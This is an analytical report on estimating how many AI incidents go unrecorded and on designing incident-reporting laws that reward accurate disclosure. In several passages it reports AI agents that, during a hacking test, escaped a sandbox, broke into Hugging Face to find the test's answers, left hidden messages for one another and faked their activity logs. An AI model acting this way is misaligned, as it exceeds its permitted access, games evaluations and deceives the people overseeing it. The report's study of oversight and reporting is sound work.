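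Reviewers often can't decide whether an entry is real, especially on a list of allegations. Suppose they confirm 50 of the 100, reject 30 and cannot settle 20. Between 150 and 210 of the 300 entries are then real, and *N* is between 750 and 1,050 before accounting for sampling error. Reporting both ends is better than making reviewers guess about the unsettled 20. *Sharp bounds under contaminated or corrupted sampling with verification* (Dominitz and Sherman, 2004) derives the tightest limits that partly verified data can support and applies them to measurements of pollutants.

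### If the known events were unusually prominent

The estimate assumes that the 50 known events were as likely to reach the list as any other incident. Events that a researcher can find are usually more prominent than other incidents. If the 50 came from lawsuits covered by the press, the list would include a larger share of them than of ordinary incidents, and 0.20 would be too high.

Suppose the list includes 20% of prominent incidents and 2% of quiet ones, and a fifth of all incidents are prominent. The overall recording rate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2%, or 5.6%, and *N* is 210 ÷ 0.056, or 3,750. That is more than three times the original estimate and twice the top of its range, because the range accounted for chance variation in the sample but assumed the sample was representative.

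The bias can also go the other way. If the known events came from confidential settlements, the list would probably have missed more of them than usual, and the estimate of *N* would be too high.

The best remedy is to find known events through a source that does not depend on publicity, such as a random survey of users or a company's complaint log. Because this sample of confirmed events works like the second list in capture-recapture, it must not draw on the newspapers that feed the incident list. An analyst can also estimate prominent and quiet incidents separately. If none of 25 quiet events is on the incident list, however, the recording rate for that group could be anything from zero to about 11%, so the data support a minimum number of quiet incidents but no maximum.

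### Bounds without an audit

A user who can't audit a list may still be able to say how bad its errors could be. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, assume a maximum share λ of erroneous records and work out which true values are consistent with the data. They treat any single figure within those limits as a guess.

Their example is US household income in 1989. The Census Bureau's published data put 51.5% of households below $30,000, but the bureau had filled in missing answers for up to 12.1% of all households. If nothing is known about those households, the true share could be as low as 39.4% (51.5 − 12.1) or as high as 63.6% (51.5 + 12.1). If households that failed to answer had the same distribution of incomes as the rest, the limits narrow to 44.8% and 58.6%.

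Both calculations apply to incident lists, for different kinds of error. Suppose 120 of 300 entries (40%) concern chatbots and at most 45 entries (15%) are wrong:

- If the 45 are real incidents with the wrong label, between 75 and 165 of the 300 concern chatbots, or 25% to 55%.
- If the 45 are false and belong off the list, 255 remain. Between 75 and 120 of those concern chatbots, or 29% to 47%.

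These limits are reliable only if the cap is. The withdrawn ransomware paper attributed 80.8% of 2,811 attacks to groups that use AI, but gave plain evidence of AI use for only one group, which made 74 attacks. If the labels on the other groups could all be wrong, the share could be anywhere from 2.6% to 100%, and the lower figure holds only if that one group used AI in all 74 attacks.

Later work allows separate caps on over-reporting and under-reporting. *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024) derives limits for yes-or-no answers when earlier studies or administrative records show how often people misreport. In the Stanford and McKinsey survey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident. If at most 2% of organisations without an incident wrongly reported one, and at most half of those with an incident did not report it, the true share is between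 (8 − 2)/98, about 6%, and 8/0.5, or 16%. These caps are only illustrative, because nobody has measured either error rate for AI incidents.

*Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (2022) describes a similar method for estimating the effect of a policy. The analyst chooses the largest plausible share of misclassified cases, and the estimated effect becomes a range that widens as that share increases. The simpler version assumes that errors are unrelated to the outcome. Deliberate misreporting would often break that assumption, and the alternative version needs several independent data sources.

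### Why the upper limit is harder

Unrecorded incidents are harder to bound than wrong entries because there could be almost any number of them. Manski and Molinari (2020) faced this problem in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. By April 6, 2020, about 0.5% of people in Illinois had taken a test. Positive results gave a minimum number of infections, but the untested 99.5% could all have been infected or all healthy.

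They narrowed the range by assuming that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. The assumption was credible because people generally needed symptoms or a known contact to get a test. They also assumed that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative were infected. The range for Illinois became 0.1% to 51.7%, still very wide but half as wide as before. The same approach put the highest possible death rate among infected people in Italy at 8.6%, compared with 12.5% among confirmed cases.

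A chatbot company could use this method on its own logs. Suppose users flag 10,000 of a million conversations and reviewers find that 2,000 of those were harmful. Without further assumptions, the total number of harmful conversations could be anywhere from 2,000 to 992,000, since any of the 990,000 unflagged ones could have been harmful. If unflagged conversations are no more likely to be harmful than flagged ones, the maximum falls to 200,000. That assumption seems safe for insults, but not for a chatbot that encourages a delusion, since a user who believes the delusion may be especially unlikely to flag the conversation.

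### Models of under-reported counts

Bayesian models combine data with a prior, a statement of which values were plausible beforehand, and produce a probability for each possible total. In the standard model for under-reported counts, the true number of events follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and each event has the same chance *s* of being recorded. The recorded number then follows a Poisson distribution with mean *s*μ. A true mean of 1,050 with 20% recording and a true mean of 420 with 50% recording both give a recorded mean of 210, so the recorded counts can be used to estimate *s*μ but not *s* or μ separately.

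A flat prior, which treats every recording rate *s* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, is not a neutral way round this problem. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) points out that, with standard priors on the event rate, it makes the expected true number of events infinite. With one such prior on the event rate, the 210 real entries leave the flat prior on *s* unchanged. The model then gives a 50% chance that *N* is above 420, a 10% chance that it is above 2,100 and a 1% chance that it is above 21,000. These probabilities fall so slowly as *N* grows that its average is infinite.

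Adding the 50 known events, 10 of which were recorded, fixes this. The same model then gives an expected total of about 1,070, close to the simple estimate. The model adds little here, but it becomes useful when estimating many places or periods at once.

Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, used a hierarchical model to estimate missed tuberculosis cases in 557 Brazilian regions. Nobody had complete regional counts, but the World Health Organization had estimated that Brazil detected 91%, 84% and 87% of cases in 2012, 2013 and 2014. They based their prior on those figures and widened it as a precaution. Their results suggested that tens of thousands of cases a year may have gone unreported. Regions where few patients started treatment promptly had about two-thirds the reporting rate of regions where nearly all did.

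Stoner and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data with known answers. Its 95% intervals were reliable unless the prior was both confident and far from the truth. Complete counts for some places reduced the uncertainty more than a stronger prior did. For AI, this favours a thorough count in a few hospitals or police forces over an expert's guess at the national recording rate.

The analyst also has to decide whether a variable affects the harm, the reporting or both, because this can't be determined from the model. Press coverage plausibly affects only reporting, but the number of users affects both, because a popular chatbot harms more people and attracts more journalists. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) describes a similar overlap in data on injuries from violence, where every variable that influenced reporting also influenced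 the true rate. The two effects could be separated only by adding constraints.

All of these models assume that every recorded event is real. Entering the raw count of 300 with a recording rate of 0.20 would give 1,500 instead of 1,050, so the audit for false entries has to come before the model.

### Arguing from the direction of the bias

Few papers on AI incidents calculate bounds. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend Manski's bounds for incident databases but leave the calculation to future work. They also recommend the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain away an association. For a risk ratio *RR*, it is *RR* + √(*RR*(*RR* − 1)).

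The E-value would be too reassuring about misreporting. Suppose a database shows three times the harm rate for highly automated systems as for supervised ones. The E-value is 5.4, so a hidden cause would need a more than fivefold link to both automation and harm to explain the difference. A threefold difference in recording rates would explain it alone, which is plausible if failures of unsupervised systems make better news stories.

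More often, researchers argue that the known biases all lower the count, so the true number must be at least as high. Mengesha and colleagues argue this about incident databases, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues about their count of scheming-related incidents. The argument works when the share of entries that are distinct, real cases exceeds the share of real cases that get recorded. Only 3 of the OECD monitor's 77 self-harm matches for 2025, about 4%, were distinct cases, so 77 is a safe minimum only if the monitor caught less than 4% of real cases. That may well be true of cases in private conversations, but the argument would then depend entirely on the low recording rate.

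Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods. The monitor's biases were not stable, because the share of its matches that were distinct cases fell from 12.5% (one of eight) for 2024 to 4% for 2025. These percentages are rough because there were so few cases, but a rise in general stories about chatbots would produce the same pattern.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the rate of AI incidents is falling. They combined public incidents, lawsuits and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic into one index, and several measures of AI use into another. By 2025 the incident index was 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index was 19.3 times its 2023 level, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They say the true decline is probably steeper, because the company figures include harm that was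 prevented and may contain duplicates.

That follows only if this kind of inflation grew. Both indices start at 1 in 2023, so a constant proportion of surplus reports would cancel out. Trout and colleagues also suspect that under-reporting to the AI Incident Database is growing, which would make the true decline smaller. They removed each data source in turn, then each pair, and the ratio still fell in 44 of 45 versions. These tests show that no single source accounts for the result, but they can't detect an error that all the sources share, such as companies keeping quiet about internal failures.

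### How much misreporting would reverse the conclusion

The direction of a bias matters less than its size. A user can work out how large an error would have to be to make a claim false, and then ask whether evidence rules out an error of that size:

1. Write the claim as a comparison, such as "more than 500 incidents happened" or "incidents rose".
2. Find the recording rate or false share at which the two sides of the comparison are equal.
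3. Compare that value with the audit, the known events or, failing those, what is known about how the list works.
4. Repeat the calculation with both errors at the unfavourable ends of their ranges.

In the worked example, the claim of "more than 500 incidents" would be false if the list recorded more than 42% of incidents, because 210 ÷ 0.42 is 500. The sample puts the recording rate at no more than 33%. Even at 33%, and with a 40% false share, *N* is about 550, so the claim still holds. A claim of "more than 1,000" would be false if the recording rate were 21% instead of 20%, so the estimate can't support that claim.

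For a trend, the user compares two periods, 1 and 2:

*N*₂/*N*₁ = (*R*₂/*R*₁) × (1 − *f*₂)/(1 − *f*₁) × (*s*₁/*s*₂)

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a ratio of 1.55. If the false share stayed the same, a rise in the recording rate from 20% to 31% would account for the whole increase. If the recording rate stayed the same, so would a rise in the false share from 10% to 42%. Smaller changes in both would also be enough, such as recording rising to 25% and the false share to 28%. One of the database's editors has said that closer media attention explains part of the growth, so errors of this size are plausible. Harm may have increased, but these totals do not establish that it did.

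Other trends survive larger errors:

| Claim | What would cancel it |
|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents on X rose 4.9-fold in five months | Recording 4.9 times as complete, or 80% of the last month's incidents false and none of the first month's |
| Frontier AI incidents per unit of use fell by 80% in two years | Recording falling to a fifth of its 2023 level |
| Harmful replies per self-harm conversation fell by 45% in a year | A 2025 estimate 1.8 times too low |

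The claim about scheming is the hardest to explain by reporting alone. Even if recording grew 1.7-fold, as fast as general discussion of the subject, about 65% of the last month's incidents would have to be false for there to have been no real increase.

The claim that incidents per unit of use are falling is less secure than the 80% figure suggests. Business spending on frontier AI grew 25-fold over those two years, much of it in settings where failures rarely become public. Trout and colleagues' only comparison within one company shows a much smaller fall. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. A slight fall in the share of harmful content that OpenAI caught would account for that drop.

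The fall in harmful replies is the weakest of the three. Mengesha and colleagues allowed each harm figure to be wrong by a factor of two, which is more than the 1.8 needed to erase the decline.

### Which uses a count can bear

The same list can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another.

| Use | What the user needs |
|---|---|
| Showing that a harm exists | One well-documented case |
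| Giving a minimum number | A check for false entries |
| Showing a trend | Evidence that recording and the false share changed less than the count |
| Ranking companies | Similar recording rates, and figures for use |
| Triggering a legal duty | Verified events that meet the legal definition |

Proof that a harm exists doesn't depend on the recording rate. The user should describe the best-documented case, because a large total adds nothing to the proof and gives opponents weak entries to attack.

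As a minimum, the user can cite the 70 entries that the reviewers confirmed, or about 180 for the whole list if the false share is at the top of its range. Either minimum covers only the kind of harm the list can detect. Jiao and colleagues warn that slow harms to children, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone reports. They also caution against treating their figures as global.

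Differences in reporting overturn rankings more easily than other conclusions. If company A has 60 entries and company B has 40, they would have had the same number of incidents if A's were 1.5 times as likely to be listed. Allmendinger and colleagues note that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* warns that its counts reflect who publishes, because one research site supplies the largest block of records and companies with mature disclosure programmes are more visible. A company can therefore move up the list by disclosing more of its incidents.

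Tesla's share of driver-assistance crash reports, about 85%, is a harder case. For all other carmakers combined to have had as many crashes as Tesla, the share of their crashes that they report would have to be less than a fifth of Tesla's. Given how Ford learned of two fatal crashes, a gap that large is possible for minor crashes, though less likely for fatal ones. Without mileage data, even a correct ranking by number of crashes would not show whose system is more dangerous.

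Using a count to trigger legal rules requires the most care, because companies will dispute individual entries. Suppose stricter rules apply once a product causes 250 incidents in a year. The list has 300 entries, but only about 210 are real, so the list alone does not show that the product meets the threshold. The estimated total of 1,050 is far above the threshold and could justify an investigation, but it does not identify the 250 incidents that a regulator would have to prove.

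### Wording for a policy brief

A brief should say what the number counts, how much checking it has had and what it can't show. With both samples, it could read:

The list has 300 entries for the year. Reviewers checked 100 at random and rejected 30, which suggests that about 210 of the 300 are real. Of 50 incidents known from insurance claims, the list included 10. If those 50 are typical of all incidents, about 1,050 occurred, with a range of 640 to 1,870 from sampling error alone. Incidents that never led to a claim may be less likely to reach the list, so the total could be higher. This estimate covers only one year, so it cannot show a trend.

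Most briefs will have no audit to cite. For the AI Incident Database, a fair version would be:

The AI Incident Database lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, including unproven allegations. Press attention to AI also grew. If the share of incidents that reached the database rose from 20% to 31%, that would explain the whole increase, but nobody has measured that share.

For a comparison between companies:

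Company A appears in 60 entries and Company B in 40. Company A may have more users or disclose more of its failures, so these figures do not show which company's product is safer.

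## Writing reporting rules that reward accurate reports

Analysts rarely know how many incidents a list has missed, so they have to hedge their estimates. The companies that run AI systems often know, or could find out, and a law can require them to disclose it. But a badly written law can give companies a reason not to look for incidents, or to report so many trivial ones that nobody reads the reports. Economists have studied both problems for decades, mostly in company accounts and bank reports.

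### When silence counts against a company

Suppose ten AI companies had 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 serious incidents last year, and customers prefer safer companies. Each company can publish its number, with proof, or publish nothing. If all ten stay silent, customers assume the average of 4.5, so the companies with 0 to 4 incidents gain by publishing. The five still silent now average 7, so the companies with 5 and 6 publish too. By the same reasoning, the companies with 7 and 8 then publish. Only the company with 9 stays silent, and everyone can work out its number. Economists call this unravelling, and Grossman and Milgrom each described it in 1981.

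Unravelling works only if readers can check the evidence, publishing costs little, customers notice silence and assume the worst, and everyone knows that the company has the information. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) analyses the case where the company may not have it. Readers then can't tell whether a silent company has bad news or no information, so they judge silence less harshly, and companies with bad records can stay silent and pass as uninformed.

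A simple version shows how much they can hide. Let safety records run evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and let *u* be the chance that a company doesn't know its own record. A company that does know will publish if its record is better than the average readers assume for silent companies. At the cut-off *c*, the two are equal:

*c* = [*u*/2 + (1 − *u*)*c*²/2] ÷ [*u* + (1 − *u*)*c*], which gives *c* = √*u* ÷ (1 + √*u*)

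| Chance that a company does not know its record | Share of informed companies that stay silent |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 50% | 41% |

The companies that choose not to report are always the ones with the worst records. A 1% chance that a company doesn't know its own record is enough to let the worst 9% stay silent and be mistaken for companies that don't know.

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Google DeepMind, Meta and others had disclosed nothing comparable to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026. Some developers later found incidents they had not known about. But Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer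 and Presta. Outsiders could not tell whether a developer that reported nothing was unaware of an incident or was withholding it.

### What opposing sides can bring out

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, showed that when the people supplying evidence want opposite things, competition between them can lead even an unsceptical judge to the decision that full information would support. This requires that whenever the judge leans towards a wrong decision, somebody prefers the right one and can prove the case for it. It also requires that each side can leave out evidence that hurts it but cannot invent any.

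In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked who will search for evidence. If an investigator is rewarded only for changing the judge's mind, finding evidence for both sides earns nothing because it cancels out. An investigator who has found evidence for one side therefore has a reason to stop. Two partisans, each paid to win, will both keep searching, and this can cost less than paying one person to search for evidence on both sides.

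Crashes of self-driving cars come fairly close to these conditions because outsiders also keep records of them. Harm from chatbots usually doesn't, since a campaigner with a screenshot can't prove that it is genuine. Both sides may also want silence, as when a company settles confidentially with a victim who values privacy. Lawmakers could bring chatbots closer to the conditions by giving users, or the families of users who have died, a right to the full log of the user's conversations.

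### The price of hiding an incident

When these pressures fail, the law has to make hiding an incident cost more than reporting it. Suppose hiding an incident saves a company $2 million in lawsuits and lost sales, and the chance of discovery is 5%. A company that cares only about money will hide the incident unless 5% of the penalty exceeds $2 million, so the penalty must exceed $40 million. In general, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the chance of discovery.

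California's SB 53, the first US state law on the safety of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. That would not deter a company from hiding an incident to save $2 million, even if discovery were certain. At a 5% chance of discovery, the fine outweighs only gains below $50,000. A California Assembly analysis shows that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, which would have outweighed gains of up to $500,000. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for developers of general-purpose models. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined €300 million, which would outweigh gains of up to €15 million at the same 5% chance of discovery.

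The penalty can go beyond a fine, as it did when Cruise lost its permits, but a small developer with no permit to lose may face little else.

Lawmakers can also raise the chance of discovery or reduce the gain from hiding incidents. If regulators audited a fifth of companies each year and each audit caught half of the hidden incidents, the chance of discovery would rise from 5% to about 14.5%, and the penalty needed would fall to about $13.8 million. If $1.5 million of the $2 million gain came from avoiding regulators' own sanctions, waiving those sanctions for prompt reporters would cut the gain to $500,000. A $10 million penalty would then be enough, even with a 5% chance of discovery.

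Penalties for late reports can also discourage reporting. If a late report costs $1 million and an undiscovered incident costs nothing, a company that has missed the deadline will do better to stay silent. The penalty for a late but voluntary report should therefore be well below the expected cost of hiding the incident.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a kind of bond, in which developers pay money upfront and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. This makes the penalty easier to collect, but somebody still has to discover the hidden incidents.

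### Fines that produce useless reports

Heavy penalties for failing to report can make reports less informative, an effect that the deterrence calculation omits. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2011) studies banks, which face fines if they fail to report transactions that turn out to be money laundering. As the fines rise, banks report transactions that look less and less suspicious, until investigators can learn little from any single report.

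With the $40 million penalty and a 5% chance of discovery, a missed incident costs the company $2 million on average. If a report costs $1,000 to file, the company will report any event with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being reportable. Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. A $20,000 fee would raise the company's cut-off to about 1 in 95, but it would also discourage some reports of real incidents.

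Lawmakers could instead reserve the $40 million fine for knowing concealment and cap the fine for an honest misjudgement at $1 million. The company would then report an uncertain event only if the chance that it was reportable exceeded 1 in 50. Amazon made its million hotline reports about its AI training data under rules that punish missed reports and require no particular detail.

Listed companies responded similarly to the SEC's rule on material cyber incidents. Jenner & Block's *The SEC’s Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions* reports that some disclosed incidents under the rule before they had found any material effect, presumably out of caution. In May 2024, Erik Gerding, a senior SEC official, encouraged companies to put voluntary disclosures under a different item of the form. AI reporting forms could likewise have one box for events that meet the legal test and another for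 events that companies report as a precaution.

If the largest penalty applies only to knowing concealment, a company can avoid it by not finding out about incidents, which is the problem Dye identified. The law therefore also needs to require companies to look for incidents, with a separate penalty for failing to do so.

### Where to set the threshold

Several AI reporting laws apply now or will soon. A developer covered by the first three rules in this table may have to report the same event to different offices, using different definitions.

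| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and some deployers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | National authorities | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
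| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | State authorities | 72 hours |

The Hugging Face breach tested two of these definitions. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their safety filters off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the environment to the outside and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

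SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of incident. Tampering with a model's weights and losing control of a model count only if someone dies or is injured. The third kind is actual harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

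In August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Nobody was reported hurt, so the breach did not meet the injury criteria. It came closer to meeting the deception criterion, because outside investigators found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. The exception for tests arguably did not apply, since OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception, although KQED took the exception to cover the breach. Even without the exception, the state would still have had to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is a vague standard.

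Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in California, New York or Illinois. An official count under these laws could therefore be zero in a year when agents broke into several companies, and a legislator could easily take that as evidence of safety.

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. The EU's definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably excludes the breach, although non-binding guidance from the European Commission includes cybersecurity breaches. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

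GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. A hospital study cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* supports including near misses. Fewer than 1% of the safety incidents reported in that study caused major harm and about 82% caused no harm, so a rule limited to deaths and injuries would have missed most of them.

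The exception for tests makes sense because testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and a law that counted every test failure would penalise the companies that test most. Lawmakers could exempt failures that stay inside the test environment and require a report when a model reaches anyone else's systems. That rule could have covered the Hugging Face case without an argument about catastrophic risk.

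Loose definitions also let companies avoid reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* describes carmakers that exploited unclear federal requirements by denying that defects existed or were related to safety. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

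### Deadlines and the duty to look

Short deadlines let officials respond quickly, but the first report will contain more mistakes. Article 73 deals with this by allowing an incomplete first report and a fuller one later. The Medicare breach in Australia shows why this helps. OpenAI waited a month after discovering it, then wrote to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. The fuller report should keep the first one's case number, as follow-ups to drug reports do.

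All these deadlines reward late discovery if they run only from the day the company notices the incident. OpenAI would have broken a 15-day deadline by waiting a month after it noticed the Medicare breach, but not by taking even longer to notice it. Anthropic would probably have met such a deadline for its false tip to the Philadelphia police. Regulators should therefore also compare how long companies take to discover incidents.

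A duty to look has to specify what companies must do, or they can meet it with a token effort. GovAI proposes that regulators specify which data developers must keep and require more reliable ways to identify which agent did what. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used. Agents also have to be unable to edit these records, because OpenAI's agents faked some of their activity logs.

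US federal policy has begun to reward companies for looking for problems. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that new guidance for prosecutors reviewing a company's compliance highlights real-time monitoring and independent testing. A company that can show good monitoring should therefore have a better defence. But prosecutors apply this guidance after something has gone wrong, so it may not influence a company that expects never to face them.

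SB 53 requires large developers to report to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, with a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. These summaries describe risk and do not count incidents.

### Protecting people who report

US aviation has the best-known system for encouraging candour. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send accounts of errors and close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. NASA has no power to punish airlines or pilots, and it removes names before sharing a report. With some exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports in enforcement. It will also waive the penalty for many accidental violations if the pilot can prove they filed a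 report within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

The system has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*, it has revealed hazards that no other source showed. However, its reports are voluntary, so their number can't show how often close calls happen. The total from a confidential AI reporting system would be just as unsuitable for tracking trends, and officials should keep it separate from the count of mandatory reports.

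The system is hard to copy. US railways set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. AI companies may be more like railways than airlines. They compete over technical details that a useful report would reveal, and few of their workers belong to unions, which help run some of the FAA's other programmes.

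SB 53 protects employees who disclose in good faith a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, according to the California Legislature's summary. But lawmakers removed contractors from the protection, and AI companies give contractors a lot of testing and data work. If insiders raise the chance of discovery from 5% to 10%, they halve the penalty needed to deter concealment, so leaving out contractors, who see incidents first-hand, weakens deterrence.

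Protection for companies is more controversial, because it can excuse the negligence that caused the harm. Both GovAI and IAPS propose safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences of reporting. A narrow safe harbour could exclude companies that report late or leave out facts they know, and could let victims keep their right to sue. Companies would then still have some incentive to hide incidents because, as Hoefer points out, plaintiffs can use a candid report.

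### From threats to leniency in Washington

The White House tried to encourage reporting with threats in October 2026 and with protection in November. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that its new task force on AI risk, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's visa applications by telling companies to report and fix rogue behaviour at once. The task force's leaders warned that late notice and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated". But no federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). The task force also did not say what the consequences would be, so companies had no stated penalty to include in the deterrence calculation.

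At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle the government's approach. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting and that defence official Emil Michael will build the reporting channel.

The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance with a much broader definition than California's. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The Hugging Face breach easily fits this definition. The guidance also defines near misses and asks companies to preserve evidence and investigate root causes.

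In November, task force officials urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that companies would report more. Eastland (2026) reports in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* that an official said previous standards might have a chilling effect. Limiting liability reduces the gain from hiding an incident, which the October threat did not do. But companies could still face private lawsuits, and agencies may not follow the advice.

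If they do, companies will have a reason to clear their backlogs before the leniency ends. Reports could then rise sharply in 2027 and fall in 2028 with no change in how AI systems behave.

### Audits, forms and public access

Random audits raise the chance of discovering misreporting. They also supply the two samples needed to estimate the true number of incidents, one from the reports and one from user complaints and security logs. If auditors find no unreported incidents among 300 randomly drawn complaints, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of complaints involve one.

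Complaints to companies are a good starting point for reporting rules, because the public rarely complains to officials. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, while 10% told a government agency. China has required generative AI services to give users a way to report problems since 2023.

Auditors also need access that the company does not control. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the Hugging Face breach but limited them to 18 days of activity, even though it had detected irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits, but SB 53 does not. GovAI recommends independent investigations only of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses,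 so they would not replace random checks of ordinary reports.

A good reporting form makes audits cheaper and lets other people do some of the checking. Its most useful fields separately record facts that a single checkbox would combine.

| Field | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| What the AI did: caused the harm, contributed to it, or was merely present | Counting a broken cable in an AI scanner as an AI failure |
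| Who directed the AI: its user, an attacker, or nobody | Mixing hacking by criminals with agents that exceed their instructions |
| Type of reporter, and any stake in the outcome | Mistaking a law firm's or vendor's campaign for a rise in harm |
| Legally required, or filed as a precaution | Counting doubtful events as confirmed ones |
| Dates of the event, discovery and report | Mistaking a cleared backlog for a surge |

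The question about the AI's role should require evidence, because experts disagree about causes. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames recent test failures on faulty test environments, not on models outsmarting the people overseeing them. Ezell and colleagues allow for several causes at once, including the system's design, the conditions it worked in and the agent's own errors. Under their approach, a company could record both a misbehaving agent and a badly built test environment as causes.

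Reporting systems should publish the type of reporter even when they withhold the name. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. They call for easier ways to report and strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest.

Public access is the weakest part of the current laws. California, New York and the EU do not require officials to publish individual reports, and EU reports under Articles 55 and 73 go to separate authorities that nobody has told to combine them, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If researchers had access to the list of reports, they could at least compare it with news stories and court records.

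### Cost, secrecy and false alarms

The cost of reporting falls hardest on small companies. SB 53 and similar laws avoid most of this cost by covering only a few large developers, but they also leave out most of the businesses that use AI. Extending the full duty to every business with a chatbot would be excessive. A short form for serious harm, sent to a single office, would cost much less. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already works this way, taking reports of oil spills and rail accidents and passing them to the right agencies.

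Companies have a stronger case for keeping some details secret than others. The Hugging Face breach began with an unknown software flaw, and publishing the flaw before it was fixed would have helped criminals. A report might also reveal an unreleased product or a customer's private conversation. These reasons don't apply to the date, the type of harm, the AI's role or the number of people affected. Regulators could publish those fields immediately and the written account after a fixed period, such as 90 days, unless the company shows why it needs longer.

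False alarms are the hardest objection to answer, because lower thresholds and heavier fines both add to them. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites an account of tens of thousands of incidents involving the leading AI companies. If regulators received 20,000 reports a year and spent two hours on each, they would need about 22 full-time reviewers. A report that required action within a day could sit unread among the others.

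Regulators can limit the problem by requiring individual reports only when an AI system harms someone or accesses outside systems without permission. Companies could report lesser events as quarterly totals and keep the underlying records open to random audit. The public data has to include those totals and the number of events each one covers. Otherwise they would be hidden from the public, as device makers' summary reports once were. Regulators could start with a high threshold for individual reports and lower it only if audits find serious problems among the events in the quarterly totals.
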